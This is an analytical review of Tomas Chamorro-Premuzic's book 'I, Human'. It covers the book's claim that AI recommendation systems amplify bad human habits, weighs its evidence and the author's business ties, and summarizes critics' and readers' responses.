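# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic's "I, Human" (2023): what it claims and how it was received

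## What is "I, Human" about, and what does it mean by AI?

The popular book *I, Human*, subtitled *AI, Automation, and the Quest to Reclaim What Makes Us Unique*, is about how artificial intelligence affects human behavior. The organizational psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic wrote it, and Harvard Business Review Press published it on 28 February 2023. It has eight chapters and about two hundred pages. The first chapter describes the "AI age", his name for the present period, in which software that predicts behavior shapes much of daily life. The next six each cover one bad habit, from distraction to the loss of curiosity, and the last is about how to be human.

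Chamorro-Premuzic argues that AI has already changed people for the worse, mostly by rewarding tendencies they already had, and that this deserves more attention than the disasters people usually fear from AI. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, *In the 'age of AI,' what does it mean to be smart?*, he called *I, Human* "not a book about AI, but about humans in the AI age". The reviewer for the IET, a British engineers' institution, similarly wrote that the book isn't really about technology at all.

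### The author and the timing

When the book came out, Chamorro-Premuzic was chief innovation officer of the staffing company ManpowerGroup and a professor of business psychology at University College London and Columbia University. He had previously been chief executive of Hogan Assessment Systems, which sells personality tests to employers, and had co-founded Deeper Signals, which sells soft-skills assessments. Russell Reynolds Associates (2025), a firm that advises companies on their leadership, appointed him its first chief science officer in November 2025. He also co-founded MyTrudy, a psychometric testing platform for job seekers.

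These ties matter because the book criticizes software that predicts people's behavior for profit, and Chamorro-Premuzic has spent much of his career making such predictions for profit himself. A personality test for job applicants, for example, forecasts how they will behave at work. In People Matters' *Should we worry about AI...or about humans?*, an interview timed to the book's release, he said the use of AI that interested him most was removing bias from organizations, since engineers can train an algorithm to ignore an applicant's looks or age, which no recruiter can do. He also suspected that much of the opposition to AI comes from employees who contribute little and fear being exposed. That theory is convenient for a co-founder of assessment companies, and it gives readers reason to wonder whether he is as critical of hiring software as he is of video feeds.

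Chamorro-Premuzic wrote most of the book in 2020 and 2021, at the height of the pandemic. He told McKinsey that he had almost no physical contact with anyone outside his family at the time, and that everything he did produced data for algorithms. He already had a contract for a new book, he explained in CTech's *There is probably an 80% consensus that free will is actually overrated*, and he was struck by how much he was dealing with AI and how little with other humans. Living this way could easily make screens seem like the main fact of modern life, and some of the book's gloom may be due to lockdown as much as to AI.

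Chamorro-Premuzic had developed the argument of "I, Human" and written most of the text before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, three months before the book was published. His interviews about the book therefore discuss ChatGPT much more than the book's argument does.

### What counts as AI

In the book, "AI" mostly means recommendation algorithms, software that chooses what to show people by predicting what they will click, watch or buy. The term also covers search engines, social media feeds, dating apps and the tools employers use to sift applicants. In a later article, *How AI is Impacting Our Lives*, Chamorro-Premuzic (2024) adopted the economist Ajay Agrawal's definition of AI as, at its core, a "prediction machine". It takes an input, makes a probabilistic forecast and bases its output on that forecast. Chamorro-Premuzic added that people most commonly encounter AI through product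 recommendations on shopping sites.

Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, fits this scheme less neatly than he sometimes suggests. The 2024 article treats it as another prediction machine. But about two years after ChatGPT's release, on The People Space's podcast *Lost in the Machine*, he divided AI into two kinds. "AI 1.0" is the software that helps people choose films, news, friends and partners, which he said is still how most people mostly encounter AI. "AI 2.0" is generative AI, which he called "not so much a prediction machine as a production machine".

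Both descriptions are defensible, since a language model produces text by predicting what comes next. But Chamorro-Premuzic's central mechanism needs software that predicts a particular person's behavior and acts on the prediction, as a recommendation algorithm does, so a claim that holds for a video feed may not hold for a chatbot. His main worry about chatbots is instead that people will hand over their thinking and do little with the time they save.

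The book also blurs the line between AI and other technologies. *AI is making people think faster, not smarter* (Chamorro-Premuzic, 2023), an excerpt from the book, supports its case about AI platforms with earlier evidence on television and video games, and with research on how instant Googling affects memory. Those comparisons may be good, but studies of television didn't examine recommendation algorithms, and a reader has to keep asking whether a given claim is about AI, phones, or the internet in general.

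### The dangers he leaves aside

Chamorro-Premuzic opens the book with warnings from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He notes that Musk is trying to put AI into people's brains despite his fears. Chamorro-Premuzic's own concern is a subtler threat to the mind, which "isn't mass unemployment or murderous droids", as Publishers Weekly's *I, Human* puts it. IEDP's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic reveals how AI is changing the way we live* quotes his description of it: we have "managed to somehow automate ourselves and our lives".

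Part of his reason is that no one has data on the future. On the World Economic Forum's podcast in spring 2023, he said this was why he was describing what had already happened. When the interviewer brought up a new report about 300 million jobs, he answered that such predictions are usually sensationalist and wrong.

Chamorro-Premuzic is less strict with forecasts he likes. In *5 Ways to Develop Talent for an Unpredictable Future*, he repeats the book's line that a person is less likely to lose a job to AI than to another human who uses AI. He also says that AI is creating many more jobs than it eliminates, citing a survey in which 58% of employers saw AI as a net creator of jobs. The survey came from ManpowerGroup, his own employer, and employers' expectations are weak evidence of what will happen.

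On the same World Economic Forum podcast, he guessed that generative AI was overhyped, that its accuracy probably had a ceiling, and that it would not lead to artificial general intelligence. At the end of 2026, the first two guesses look poor. The book's thesis doesn't depend on these guesses, because feeds could be making people impatient whether or not superintelligence is on the way. The book leaves out the larger dangers of AI, but that isn't evidence that they are unreal.

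When McKinsey's interviewer raised the old suspicion that people blame every new technology for everything, Chamorro-Premuzic half agreed. He thinks critics of early newspapers overreacted when they feared that nobody would meet in person any more because all the gossip would be in print. But he thinks critics of television in the 1950s had a point, because people did go on to read less. So the fact that past panics were often wrong doesn't settle the matter for him, and it shouldn't, because each claim needs its own evidence.

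### Connection, data and profit

Chamorro-Premuzic points to three conditions to explain why this is happening now. The simplest is constant connection. He likes to recall that people once waited a minute or more for a dial-up modem to connect, whereas now, he says, it is hard to disconnect for a minute or two. As a result, the software can continually observe people's behavior and respond to it.

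Datafication, which comes next, is the recording of what people do as data that software can analyze. On The People Space's podcast, Chamorro-Premuzic gave the example of office workers, who spent their days producing emails, messages and records of decisions long before most of them had heard of AI. All of this became material for algorithms. He said AI is "meaningless" without such data. He also told CTech that over ten years people had amassed more data than they had the human intelligence to analyze, so they needed some kind of AI to make sense of it.

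The last condition is that predicting people's behavior makes money. In Fast Company Middle East's *What is a human’s place in the AI future of work?* he says, "The more predictable we are, the more money AI makes". He compares this to friendship, where an unpredictable friend is hard to please on a birthday, while one who always orders the same dish is easy to please. On this account, a company that sells forecasts of its users' behavior would prefer predictable users, and so has an incentive to narrow what they do.

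The incentive is plausible, but it doesn't prove that platforms act on it. A platform may also lose money when its users get bored, which is a reason to offer variety. Chamorro-Premuzic responds to this point in a Forbes article from the ChatGPT period, where he imagines a Spotify or a Netflix that deliberately recommends things outside a user's tastes. He predicts total collapse, with everyone moving to apps that give them more of what they want. This thought experiment is extreme, since a service could mix the familiar with the new. A weaker illustration is his claim to People Matters that Google's loss of $100 billion in market value, after a single error by its chatbot Bard, shows how much value people attach to prediction. The loss shows that investors cared about chatbots, but it is weak evidence for the value of knowing what a user will click.

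### How amplification works

The book's central idea is that AI amplifies existing human tendencies by learning and rewarding them. Chamorro-Premuzic does not think AI created vanity or impatience. In *If we don’t develop these 4 human traits, ChatGPT can replace us*, published in Fast Company Middle East, he and Sunny Lee, who researches organizational behavior at University College London, wrote that the changes AI brings are often a matter of "revealing, amplifying, or augmenting existing human beliefs, habits, and adaptations".

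Software finds patterns in what people already click, scroll through, skip and buy, then offers them a short menu of options that fit those patterns. In Chamorro-Premuzic's Netflix example, a household sees four films from an enormous catalogue. It is free to refuse all four, but then it faces two hours of arguing about what to watch, so most evenings it picks one of them.

In the excerpt, Chamorro-Premuzic argues that people adapt to what the world rewards. If it rewards speed over patience, they become faster, and a habit that is rewarded too much crowds out its opposite. People then become "an exaggerated version" of themselves, he says, and are harder to change. After a year in London, he went home to Argentina, and his childhood friends asked why he was in such a hurry. Fifteen years later, he felt the same difference in pace when he returned to London from New York. The story is good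 evidence that people absorb the pace of their surroundings, but weaker evidence that they then get stuck, because he seems to have adjusted to each new city without much trouble.

Last, the changed behavior goes back into the software as new data. Chamorro-Premuzic writes that every reaction to AI improves its predictions and also adds to "the sterilisation of humanity, making our species more formulaic", in a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Self-awareness a key differentiator in a world of advancing AI* (2023). Forecasts of human behavior can become more accurate because the software gets better or because people get simpler, and he thinks both are happening. He said on The People Space's podcast that if nobody can tell whether a person or a machine wrote an email, that is partly because the person has started to write like a machine.

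A video feed shows how the loop could run, using illustrative numbers that do not come from the book. Suppose an app offers equal amounts of cooking, history, music and political quarrels, and one user is twice as likely to finish a quarrel as any other video. The app follows a crude rule in which each kind's share of the next batch equals its share of the videos the user finished. Quarrels rise from 25% of the feed to 40% in the next batch, then 57%, then 73%.

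In this example, a mild preference and a simple rule were enough to fill the user's screen with quarrels, but her taste has not changed, and she is still exactly twice as likely to finish one. Chamorro-Premuzic's claim requires her taste to change too. After some weeks, she would have to lose patience with the history videos she used to finish, so that her preference for quarrels grows from double to triple, and the app would have to adjust to that as well. Establishing this requires evidence that people themselves have changed, not just data on what platforms show them.

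The same gap explains why "mirror" only partly describes his view of AI. In the Forbes article, he writes that people are often embarrassed by what they see in the "reflection or mirror of AI". For example, a company's algorithm may keep recommending middle-aged white men for promotion because the company has always promoted them, which exposes a bias the company already had. But he also writes that the main risk of AI is that it "exacerbates" people's worst tendencies, whereas a mirror doesn't change what it reflects. This is a bigger claim, and examples of AI exposing existing tendencies don't support it.

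Chamorro-Premuzic has also conceded that these systems can predict only so much about a person. He told People Matters that Spotify predicts his taste in music very well, and Netflix his taste in films, but that each covers only a narrow range, and someone would have to combine all the models to get close to a whole person. If so, the narrowing might also be confined to the app. A listener whose music service recommends only one genre can still read widely and argue with her neighbors, unless she carries the habits she picks up on the app into the rest of her life.

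## Which human tendencies does the book say AI makes worse, and what does it recommend?

In the middle six chapters, Chamorro-Premuzic tries to show that people carry these habits from the app into the rest of their lives. Each chapter covers one of the "six maladaptive human tendencies", a phrase from *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic* (Leavy, 2023), an interview for a management journal.

### Distraction

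Chapter 2, "Weapons of Mass Distraction", draws on the economist Herbert Simon's remark that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Chamorro-Premuzic told McKinsey that attention is finite, while more and more companies and devices compete for it. He told the podcaster Lynn Thoman, in *How AI is Rewiring and Rotting our Brains*, that even in the early days of social media the main question was whether a site could make people come back. Recommendation algorithms help sites do this by learning what each person will find hardest to leave.

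People respond by trying to do several things at once. He thinks this is a delusion, because they are actually switching between tasks and losing focus with each switch. On the World Economic Forum's podcast, he said that someone who stops writing a proposal to answer a message needs about 15 to 25 minutes to regain the same level of focus. He told The People Space that multitasking is equivalent to losing 10 IQ points, about the same effect as smoking cannabis.

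Chamorro-Premuzic repeatedly says that digital distraction costs the US economy $650 billion a year, but he is inconsistent about what he compares this to. On one podcast he said it was about 15 times the cost of sick leave and health problems, and on the other he said it was about 15 times the cost of absenteeism, turnover and wellness. He is also inconsistent about whether working from home makes distraction worse. In 2023 he said there was no data on this, but in the later interview he said research shows that it does, without naming any.

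He also blames distraction for weak productivity. He says productivity rose from 2000 to about 2008 and then stalled because people spent their saved time on social media. But a global financial crisis began at the end of that period, so the timing alone can't show that social media was responsible.

### Impatience

The published excerpt from chapter 3 shows how Chamorro-Premuzic argues. He uses psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). He writes that if the AI age requires people to react quickly and rely on System 1, it shouldn't be surprising that they are becoming less patient, but he doesn't establish that the AI age requires this.

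Chamorro-Premuzic grants that trusting your gut is sometimes best. Experts can do this because they have spent thousands of hours learning, so their intuition is based on a lot of evidence. But most people, he writes, aren't experts "though they often think they are". On Twitter, they offer opinions on epidemiology as quickly and confidently as an expert would. Algorithms then show those opinions to the people most likely to agree, whose approval reinforces the posters' "delusions of expertise".

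As evidence, he cites an academic estimate that the top 10% of online rumors account for up to 36% of retweets. He explains this by saying that people share headlines that match their beliefs and may not notice when the article doesn't. That may well be true, but the estimate only describes which rumors spread. It doesn't show that people read less carefully than they used to, which he needs to show in a chapter on growing impatience. His next example, which doesn't involve AI, is that the main predictors of who wins a US presidential race are the candidate's height and whether voters would like to have a beer with them.

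The same goes for his vivid description of Hong Kong, where he says people wear out the close-door buttons in elevators and taxi doors open and close while the taxi is still moving. These examples show hurry in a busy city rather than an effect of AI.

He concedes that "patience is not always a virtue." Asking for a promotion, he notes, usually works faster than waiting for one. Refusing an unreliable client a second chance can prevent a predictable disappointment, and someone waiting for an email that never comes may miss better options. He says the right amount of patience depends on the surroundings and the problem.

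This is sensible, but it weakens the chapter's complaint. If the world has become faster, people who have become less patient may simply have adapted well. He replies that some situations still call for patience and self-control, which people may lose if the world keeps rewarding them for speed. So the argument depends on whether people are losing the ability to wait or just using it less. For example, a surgeon who skips every video after four seconds may still be patient in the operating room.

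### Bias

Chapter 4, "Taming Bias", is closer to Chamorro-Premuzic's professional work and more hopeful. He thinks software trained on biased decisions will repeat the bias, but that better data could expose and reduce it.

In myHRfuture's *How AI Can Unlock Human Potential and Make Work More Meaningful*, he explained the problem by comparing the labels people use to train software. People rarely disagree when they label trees and traffic lights, but "good manager" is much more subjective. A boss who calls someone the best person on the team may not know whether this is because of her work or because she supports Manchester United. An algorithm that learns from the boss's ratings will also learn any favoritism in them.

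The best-known example is an experimental hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it marked down women. The tool had learned from ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. Chamorro-Premuzic tells the story loosely, saying that "Amazon or Microsoft" ended up with too many middle-aged white male engineers. He concludes, "That's not because of the algorithm, that's because of the culture", and he thinks the company should be glad to have found out.

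The bias came from people, but a hiring tool can apply it to every applicant, whereas a prejudiced manager judges only a few dozen. Chamorro-Premuzic (2020) made this point in *Will AI Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring?*, warning that software which copies interviewers makes their bias "far more efficient". He proposed training it on what workers actually contribute. He also explained that recruiters can't ignore gender by trying harder, because a man who keeps telling himself not to think about it will think about it more. It may also be hard to keep gender from influencing software, because other details on a résumé often reveal it.

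Finding good data is also hard. In Fast Company Middle East's *Is AI bad for diversity?*, he and Katarina Berg, Spotify's head of human resources, conceded that many "high-performing" employees are just people whose managers called them that. They would rather use results such as sales, innovation and staff turnover. But he told the World Economic Forum that the more skilled and better paid a job is, the harder it is to know whether someone is doing it well. If so, employers will have the worst data on senior jobs, where he thinks they make their worst choices.

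A more promising suggestion in the same article is to use AI to diagnose exclusion. Email records could show whether colleagues leave minority employees out of important networks or take longer to answer them. Software would have to go through employees' email, though no one would have to decide who is a good worker. Chamorro-Premuzic told myHRfuture that such systems should be accurate, that their purpose should be disclosed, and that people should be able to opt in, benefit from the result and ideally learn something about themselves. These are good principles, but an employee may not feel free to refuse when her boss asks.

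Chamorro-Premuzic's claims about hiring software have become more modest. In 2020 he thought it "safe to assume" that automating unstructured interviews would reduce bias and improve accuracy. By October 2024, in The Week's *Human expert augmented by AI is the best hiring formula*, he said the benefits so far were mostly in cost, speed and efficiency rather than accuracy. He also warned that an algorithm trained to predict promotions might pick "Machiavellian sociopaths who are confident rather than competent". In January 2026, in Fast Company's *The surprising ways AI could reduce bias at work*, he argued that AI will never be free of bias but can sometimes be less biased than people.

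### Digital narcissism

Chapter 5 is also about confidence without competence. Chamorro-Premuzic had already written *Why Do So Many Incompetent Men Become Leaders?*, about companies that choose leaders for charisma and self-belief. In "I, Human" he argues that social media encourages everyone to be overconfident.

He gave Thoman the example of someone who posts what their cat had for breakfast, gets 15 likes and posts something equally trivial the next day. A person who walked around an office praising himself, talking over colleagues and describing his cat's breakfast would annoy everyone, but online the same behavior might make him an influencer. Users therefore gain confidence but no skill, and the most visible people gain status whether or not they know anything. He thinks this also encourages entitlement, because people who believe they deserve success have less reason to work for it.

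Chamorro-Premuzic told The People Space that phone makers added a front-facing camera because their engineers knew people were already self-obsessed. He also told Thoman that people very rarely call a post boring or its author a loser, because others would think them rude. Many people who have posted about politics have had a different experience. His account also gives the algorithm a smaller role than the chapter's argument suggests, since most of the rewards he describes come from other people.

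### Predictability

In chapter 6, Chamorro-Premuzic argues that people are coming to resemble the simple models that software makes of them. He told Thoman that short menus, like Netflix's, also make people's choices easier to predict. A random guess about which of a service's 100 films a viewer will watch is right 1% of the time. If the service shows only three and the viewer picks one, the guess is right 33% of the time. With a little data about the viewer, he said, the figure can rise to 50% or even 100%.

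The arithmetic is right, and it shows that predictions can improve a great deal without the person changing. She becomes narrower only if she stops looking beyond the three films. Chamorro-Premuzic thinks people do stop, because searching takes effort. He says that if they are equally lazy about books, restaurants and hotels, free will is "completely gone". That is a strong conclusion to draw from people accepting recommendations.

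His argument about the drawbacks of convenience is better. He told People Matters that people who hand over most of their choices have very few chances to make mistakes, and that a life arranged around past preferences leaves little room for unexpected choices. Someone who only eats at restaurants she is sure to like will eat well, but she won't discover that she likes Korean food if she expects to dislike it. He also finds it ironic that people now have to click on pictures of traffic lights to prove to computers that they are human, and that they often fail.

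### Curiosity

Chapter 7 is about "learnability", Chamorro-Premuzic's term for the desire and ability to keep learning. He told McKinsey that its essence is intellectual curiosity, or "having a hungry mind". His *Build Your Curiosity Muscle* adds that people need it to keep up as the skills required of them change.

Chamorro-Premuzic argues that AI weakens curiosity because instant answers remove the reason to ask. He told Thoman that if people can find an answer whenever they need it, they may see no point in finding it now. He also writes that even four-month-old babies are curious, and that curiosity peaks at age four or five and then declines, so by his own account much of the decline happens without AI.

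He also cites a figure that only 15% of the questions people ask Google are new. This is weak evidence of dullness, because people have always asked each other routine questions, such as what the weather will be or when the shops close, and 15% of Google searches is still a huge number of new questions.

His comments about knowledge are in tension. He told McKinsey that there is "really no advantage in being knowledgeable" now that anyone can look things up, so the advantage lies in asking good questions. But he told Thoman that people must also be able to catch AI's mistakes, which takes deep expertise in at least one or two areas. The second view is more convincing, because good questions usually come from people who already know a fair amount, and someone who knows no chemistry will have trouble noticing a wrong answer about it.

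### What he recommends

The chapters end with questionnaires that readers use to assess how AI may be affecting them. These fit Chamorro-Premuzic's view that the remedy begins with self-awareness. He told Thoman he wanted readers to feel "a little bit ashamed, guilty or embarrassed" so that they would do something about it. But he also told The Week that a good personality test doesn't take people's answers at face value, and that its validity depends on whether its scores predict performance. Without that kind of check, the questionnaires are best treated as prompts for reflection.

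Chapter 8, "How to Be Human", is about what to do next. According to the publisher's description, the book recommends curiosity, adaptability and emotional intelligence, along with the "lost virtues" of empathy, humility and self-control. Chamorro-Premuzic's general argument is that AI has probably won the "IQ battle" but the "EQ battle", over emotional intelligence, is still open, so people should work on the qualities that machines lack.

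Curiosity fits this argument well because a machine can answer questions without being curious. Chamorro-Premuzic told the World Economic Forum that it makes him sad when people use the term "deep learning" for machines.

Empathy fits less well, because Chamorro-Premuzic concedes that AI can copy it. He cites a study of US hospitals in which patients reported 40% more empathy when doctors handed their messages over to ChatGPT. He thinks this is because hospitals don't reward doctors for writing kind messages. When people object that AI isn't empathetic, funny or self-aware, he answers that most humans don't seem to be either. He still claims that people want other people to understand them, and that in-person contact will become more valuable as AI takes over more of what happens online. His example is a customer who orders coffee on an app, saves 35 seconds and is then annoyed when the barista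 says good morning.

Humility is scarce for a different reason. Both employers and social media reward its opposite. It doesn't seem especially hard to automate, since a chatbot can easily say that it might be wrong. Chamorro-Premuzic himself jokes that ChatGPT is very self-aware about its lack of self-awareness.

Chamorro-Premuzic trusts self-control least of the remedies. On The People Space's podcast, he guessed that 10% of people are really good at regulating themselves and 15% to 20% are awful at it, and said the average person checks their phone 300 times a day. He sees some value in rules, such as France's limits on contacting employees after hours or a phone-free week in Swiss schools. But he thinks bans make forbidden things more attractive, and notes that companies failed to ban Facebook and are now failing to ban ChatGPT.

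Instead he hopes for something like the slow food movement, which began in Italy as a response to fast food. He calls ChatGPT the "intellectual equivalent of fast food" and says it could create an appetite for something better. But he also points out that obesity is still widespread. Slow food improved meals for people who were interested in it without changing how most people eat, and slow thinking might have the same limited effect.

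His most distinctive advice is to be less predictable. He suggests that people imagine what AI would do in their place and then try something else, so that they surprise themselves and others. This works better as occasional advice, since following it literally would be silly. A person who always rejects the top recommendation is as predictable as one who always accepts it, and makes worse choices. But someone who picks a book from an unfamiliar shelf once a month may find a new interest, and loses only an evening if she doesn't.

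### From feeds to chatbots

Chamorro-Premuzic has extended the argument to generative AI in his columns for the business magazine Fast Company. *Will AI make thinking extinct?* (July 2025) is about cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool. People avoid thinking when they can because it takes energy, and AI can now write their emails, business strategies and code for them. He compares this to what happened to human bodies, which evolved for hunting and gathering and now spend the day sitting. Thinking could become optional, as exercise has, so he wants people to treat it as a discipline.

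If someone stops writing her own emails and her writing gets worse, the cause is lack of practice. This argument is simpler than the one about feeds because it doesn't depend on software tailored to her tastes.

The curiosity chapter also applies easily to chatbots. *How AI inhibits our curiosity, and what to do to regain it* (Chamorro-Premuzic, May 2026) describes curiosity as an itch that comes from uncertainty and goes away when people learn something. When AI immediately gives them a confident answer, they have less motivation to explore. A search engine at least gave them a list of pages to choose from, which might disagree, whereas a chatbot can settle the question in one paragraph.

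But a curious person could ask a chatbot more follow-up questions than most teachers have the patience to answer, and so learn more with it than without it. Chamorro-Premuzic accepts that this is possible but doubts that most people will bother because, as he told McKinsey, people invent technologies for efficiency, and efficiency makes them lazier.

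## How was the book received, and how does it compare with similar books?

Professional reviewers liked "I, Human", mostly for its subject and readable style. Ordinary readers were less impressed, and many complained that Chamorro-Premuzic has little to say about AI itself.

### What reviewers thought

The reviewer for Publishers Weekly called *I, Human* an "astute study" written in elegant prose, and noted that Chamorro-Premuzic sees little psychological benefit in AI. The reviewer's one clear reservation was that he "sometimes meanders away from AI", for example to praise humility as something people need before they can become competent, though the reviewer enjoyed that passage.

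The IET's reviewer suggested that the most important sentence in the book could be the one on a nearly blank page before the table of contents: "This book examines the impact of artificial intelligence on human behaviour." The reviewer thought it important because readers can tell from it not to expect a book about technology. On that view the book's meandering is deliberate, though people who bought it because its subtitle begins with "AI" may not consider that sentence enough warning.

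The Irish Tech News reviewer agreed that people should spend less time on their devices and found the book well worth reading, "even if it is perhaps a little depressing". The reviewer doubted that there was still time to do much about the problem, and also wondered whether answers to the questionnaires depend on age, because people who remember life before the internet often feel less need to check for updates. If so, a good score may reflect a reader's age rather than self-discipline.

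Two shorter reviews had no criticisms. EnterpriseAM's newsletter item *Under the Lamplight* praised Chamorro-Premuzic for neither rejecting AI nor hyping it, and IEDP summarized the chapters approvingly.

The most useful criticism came from a 2025 review in an academic journal. The reviewer highly recommended the book and thought the questionnaires would work well in classrooms, but had hoped for studies, interventions and action plans, such as cases of people who became more curious or less narcissistic. The complaint is fair, because advice to be more curious isn't much use without some idea of how people manage it. Chamorro-Premuzic more or less concedes the point: he told myHRfuture that "there is no silver bullet" and that he has no prescriptive solution.

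The same reviewer reported, as an eye-opening statistic, that distraction costs the United States 60% of its gross domestic product (GDP). That figure can't be right. The interviewer on the World Economic Forum's podcast understood the book to mean that knowledge workers account for 60% of GDP and that distraction costs $650 billion, which is less than 3% of the US economy. Whoever made the mistake, it suggests that even an academic reviewer took the book's numbers on trust.

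### Praise chosen by the publisher

Barnes & Noble's page for the book has a long list of favorable quotations, but such excerpts can omit a reviewer's criticisms. The page quotes Publishers Weekly's description of the book as "a shrewd, insightful take on the dangers of AI" but leaves out the review's remark about meandering. It also quotes the Financial Times: "this is not an AI book like others". That line is available only as a publisher's quotation, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer had reservations too.

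Two of the quotations repeat other praise, so they shouldn't be counted as additional praise. The passage credited to Developing Leaders magazine also appears in IEDP's article. The one credited to the newspaper City A.M. is almost identical to the endorsement that Octavius Black, head of the training company MindGym, gave the book before publication.

The psychologists Adam Grant and Angela Duckworth and the writer Oliver Burkeman also endorsed the book before publication. Publishers ask for such endorsements and print only favorable ones, so these endorsements show little beyond who was willing to recommend the book. According to the page, the Danish business newspaper Børsen also named it one of the best management books of 2023.

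### Readers' ratings

By March 2026, 303 people had rated the book on Goodreads, a reader-review site, giving it an average of about 3.45 out of 5. Three stars was the most common rating, while 47% gave it four or five stars and 17% gave it one or two. These ratings deserve little weight, because people choose whether to rate a book and some reviewers had free copies from the publisher.

In written reviews, several readers liked the book's psychological angle, and one thought it would make a good discussion group guide. Others found it repetitive or badly organized, though Publishers Weekly's reviewer had nearly the opposite opinion of the prose. One reader was angry about a passage on the value of feeling bad, which they read as an insult to people who use antidepressants.

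### Is it really about AI?

Many of the complaints are about what Chamorro-Premuzic counts as AI. One Goodreads reader wrote that he equates older technology with AI and builds his argument on that. Another said he treats all internet use as social media use. A third thought the arguments were neither new nor specific to AI.

He answers that AI runs the platforms. He told the World Economic Forum that people attack TikTok for being addictive, but that any such platform "relies on AI to hijack attention". This is a good answer for feeds. But in his own example of lost focus, a message from a friend or colleague interrupts the writer, and that message would be just as distracting without a predictive algorithm.

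The interviewer for People Matters asked what AI changes, given that young people already conform to their friends and schools. Chamorro-Premuzic replied that they now spend most of their time producing data for AI and are "more and more detached from the real world", which he said has never happened before. The amount of time may well be new, but it doesn't show that young people are becoming more alike. A teenager in a small town in 1990 had perhaps one group of friends to fit in with, whereas a teenager online can find people who share almost any interest.

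Chamorro-Premuzic has a better reply to the complaint that the book says nothing new. One reader couldn't see what even a "mildly informed" person would get out of it, but Chamorro-Premuzic told CTech that he wrote it for people who know nothing about the technology. Someone who has already read several books about algorithms may not be the intended reader.

### Does he support his claims?

A reader who posted the same review on Goodreads and NetGalley, a site that gives out advance copies, found the book engaging but felt some assertions lacked solid evidence. Another reader wrote that some of Chamorro-Premuzic's claims about AI's effects were conjecture and that he had conducted no study of his own. An original study is a lot to ask of a short popular book, which can reasonably rely on other people's research.

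A third reader gave a specific example. The book states that free will is an illusion but has no note supporting this, although it has about 16 pages of notes for 157 pages of text. Chamorro-Premuzic told CTech that there is "probably around 80% consensus" on this in mainstream science, without saying where the figure came from, and then called such discussions "hard to verify". The omission is odd because the book urges people to take back control of their choices.

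He usually defends himself by saying that he describes what has already happened and makes no predictions. That doesn't answer these readers, who were asking for better evidence about what has already happened.

He is sometimes more careful in conversation. On The People Space's podcast, he said it was "probably a little too soon to say" how heavy use of technology affects the brain. He pointed out that it took a long time to learn that smoking causes lung cancer, so the lack of a known effect doesn't prove there isn't one. This is true, but it applies equally to harmless habits, and people accepted that smoking was dangerous because researchers eventually found strong evidence. He also cited *The Anxious Generation* (2024), published a year after *I, Human*, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for harming young people's mental health.

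In the same interview, he said it would be "unfair" to blame social media or its AI for making people narcissistic, though he thinks they make the problem worse. He guessed that technology aggravates "maybe 20 or 30%" of the rise in anxiety, depression, loneliness and burnout. He didn't explain where the figure came from, but it is more modest than a phrase like "weapons of mass distraction" suggests.

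### Is he too negative about AI?

Several readers thought Chamorro-Premuzic neglected the benefits of AI. The People Matters interviewer told him the book seemed pessimistic about whether society could regulate itself enough to live with AI, and he answered, "Exactly." But he told McKinsey that he had tried to avoid both extremes because people tend to overreact to new technology. He said AI had also created "great opportunities".

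His more interesting reply to McKinsey was about smartphones. He said a person with a connected phone is in one sense smarter than even the smart people of the 1760s, because of everything the phone makes available. He added, though, that what people typically do with their phones shows little creativity or curiosity. The distinction is fair, and it explains how he can admire a technology and still worry about it. But he would need to compare what people do on their phones with what they did before, since many people in the 1760s presumably spent their spare time on gossip and cards.

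He is much more optimistic about AI at work and in education. He told People Matters that AI is better than "the vast majority of teachers", partly because it is free and always available. He told the World Economic Forum that software could analyze employees' messages and coach them, for example by congratulating someone for writing an email like "a high potential employee". Many employees would probably find this creepier than Netflix's recommendations. The interviewer said his optimism surprised her because his book was "quite negative", and he admitted to being "a little bit naive".

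This may be why some readers had the opposite complaint. One summed up his message as "social media bad" and "AI good". Another objected that he praises AI for making music and art without mentioning that developers train it on the work of human musicians and artists. He doesn't appear to have replied to that.

### Is it out of date?

A reader in December 2024 noticed that language models could already do some of the things Chamorro-Premuzic presents as particularly human. In February 2026 another called the book "so outdated just 3 years later", but added that this wasn't his fault.

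Chamorro-Premuzic told CTech that the arrival of ChatGPT just before publication was "good and bad": more people wanted to read about what happens when machines do our thinking, but he had already had to write the book himself. He has since applied the book's argument to chatbots in his columns, but that discussion isn't in the book.

Chamorro-Premuzic avoids failed forecasts by writing about the present, but the present he had in mind was 2020 and 2021. People still scroll through feeds, so his complaints about them hold up fairly well, but his advice has dated faster. In early 2023 he told myHRfuture that empathy and kindness were among the things machines can't display, and about two years later he was citing the hospital study of ChatGPT's empathy.

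### Does his business affect his judgment?

One Goodreads reader called the book "obviously biased" because its author is involved with companies that use AI. Chamorro-Premuzic doesn't appear to have answered this directly. The closest he comes is a list of ethical conditions for AI at work, such as accuracy and consent, which would restrain his own industry if companies followed them.

Chamorro-Premuzic is also open about his employer's interests. He told myHRfuture that ManpowerGroup was betting that recruiters would survive by acting more like career managers and talent coaches. That may be a good forecast, but a staffing company has obvious reasons to want it to come true.

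Chamorro-Premuzic is hardest on the AI that entertains people at home and most hopeful about the AI that employers buy, which fits his conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't make his claims false, but a reader can reasonably want stronger evidence for his optimism than for his criticism.

### Similar books

Many other popular books cover related topics, including the five in the table below. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote *Homo Deus*, and the technology journalist Kevin Roose wrote *Futureproof*. *The AI Mirror* is by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and *The Collision* is by Eric So, a professor at MIT's business school. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the risk of human extinction from AI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

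| Book | Kind of AI | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I, Human* (2023) | Mostly recommendation algorithms | People's bad habits get worse | Self-awareness, curiosity and self-control |
| *Homo Deus* (2016) | Future algorithms that know people better than they know themselves | Humans lose their authority and economic value | Few recommendations; ends with open questions |
| *Futureproof* (2021) | Workplace automation and recommendation algorithms | People lose their jobs and their independence | Human skills, and human involvement in critical decisions |
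| *The AI Mirror* (2024) | Machine learning, including language models | People let a reflection of the past limit their future | Practical wisdom, and technology with more humane aims |
| *The Collision* (2026) | Mainly chatbots | Thinking skills decline | Learning to think before relying on AI |
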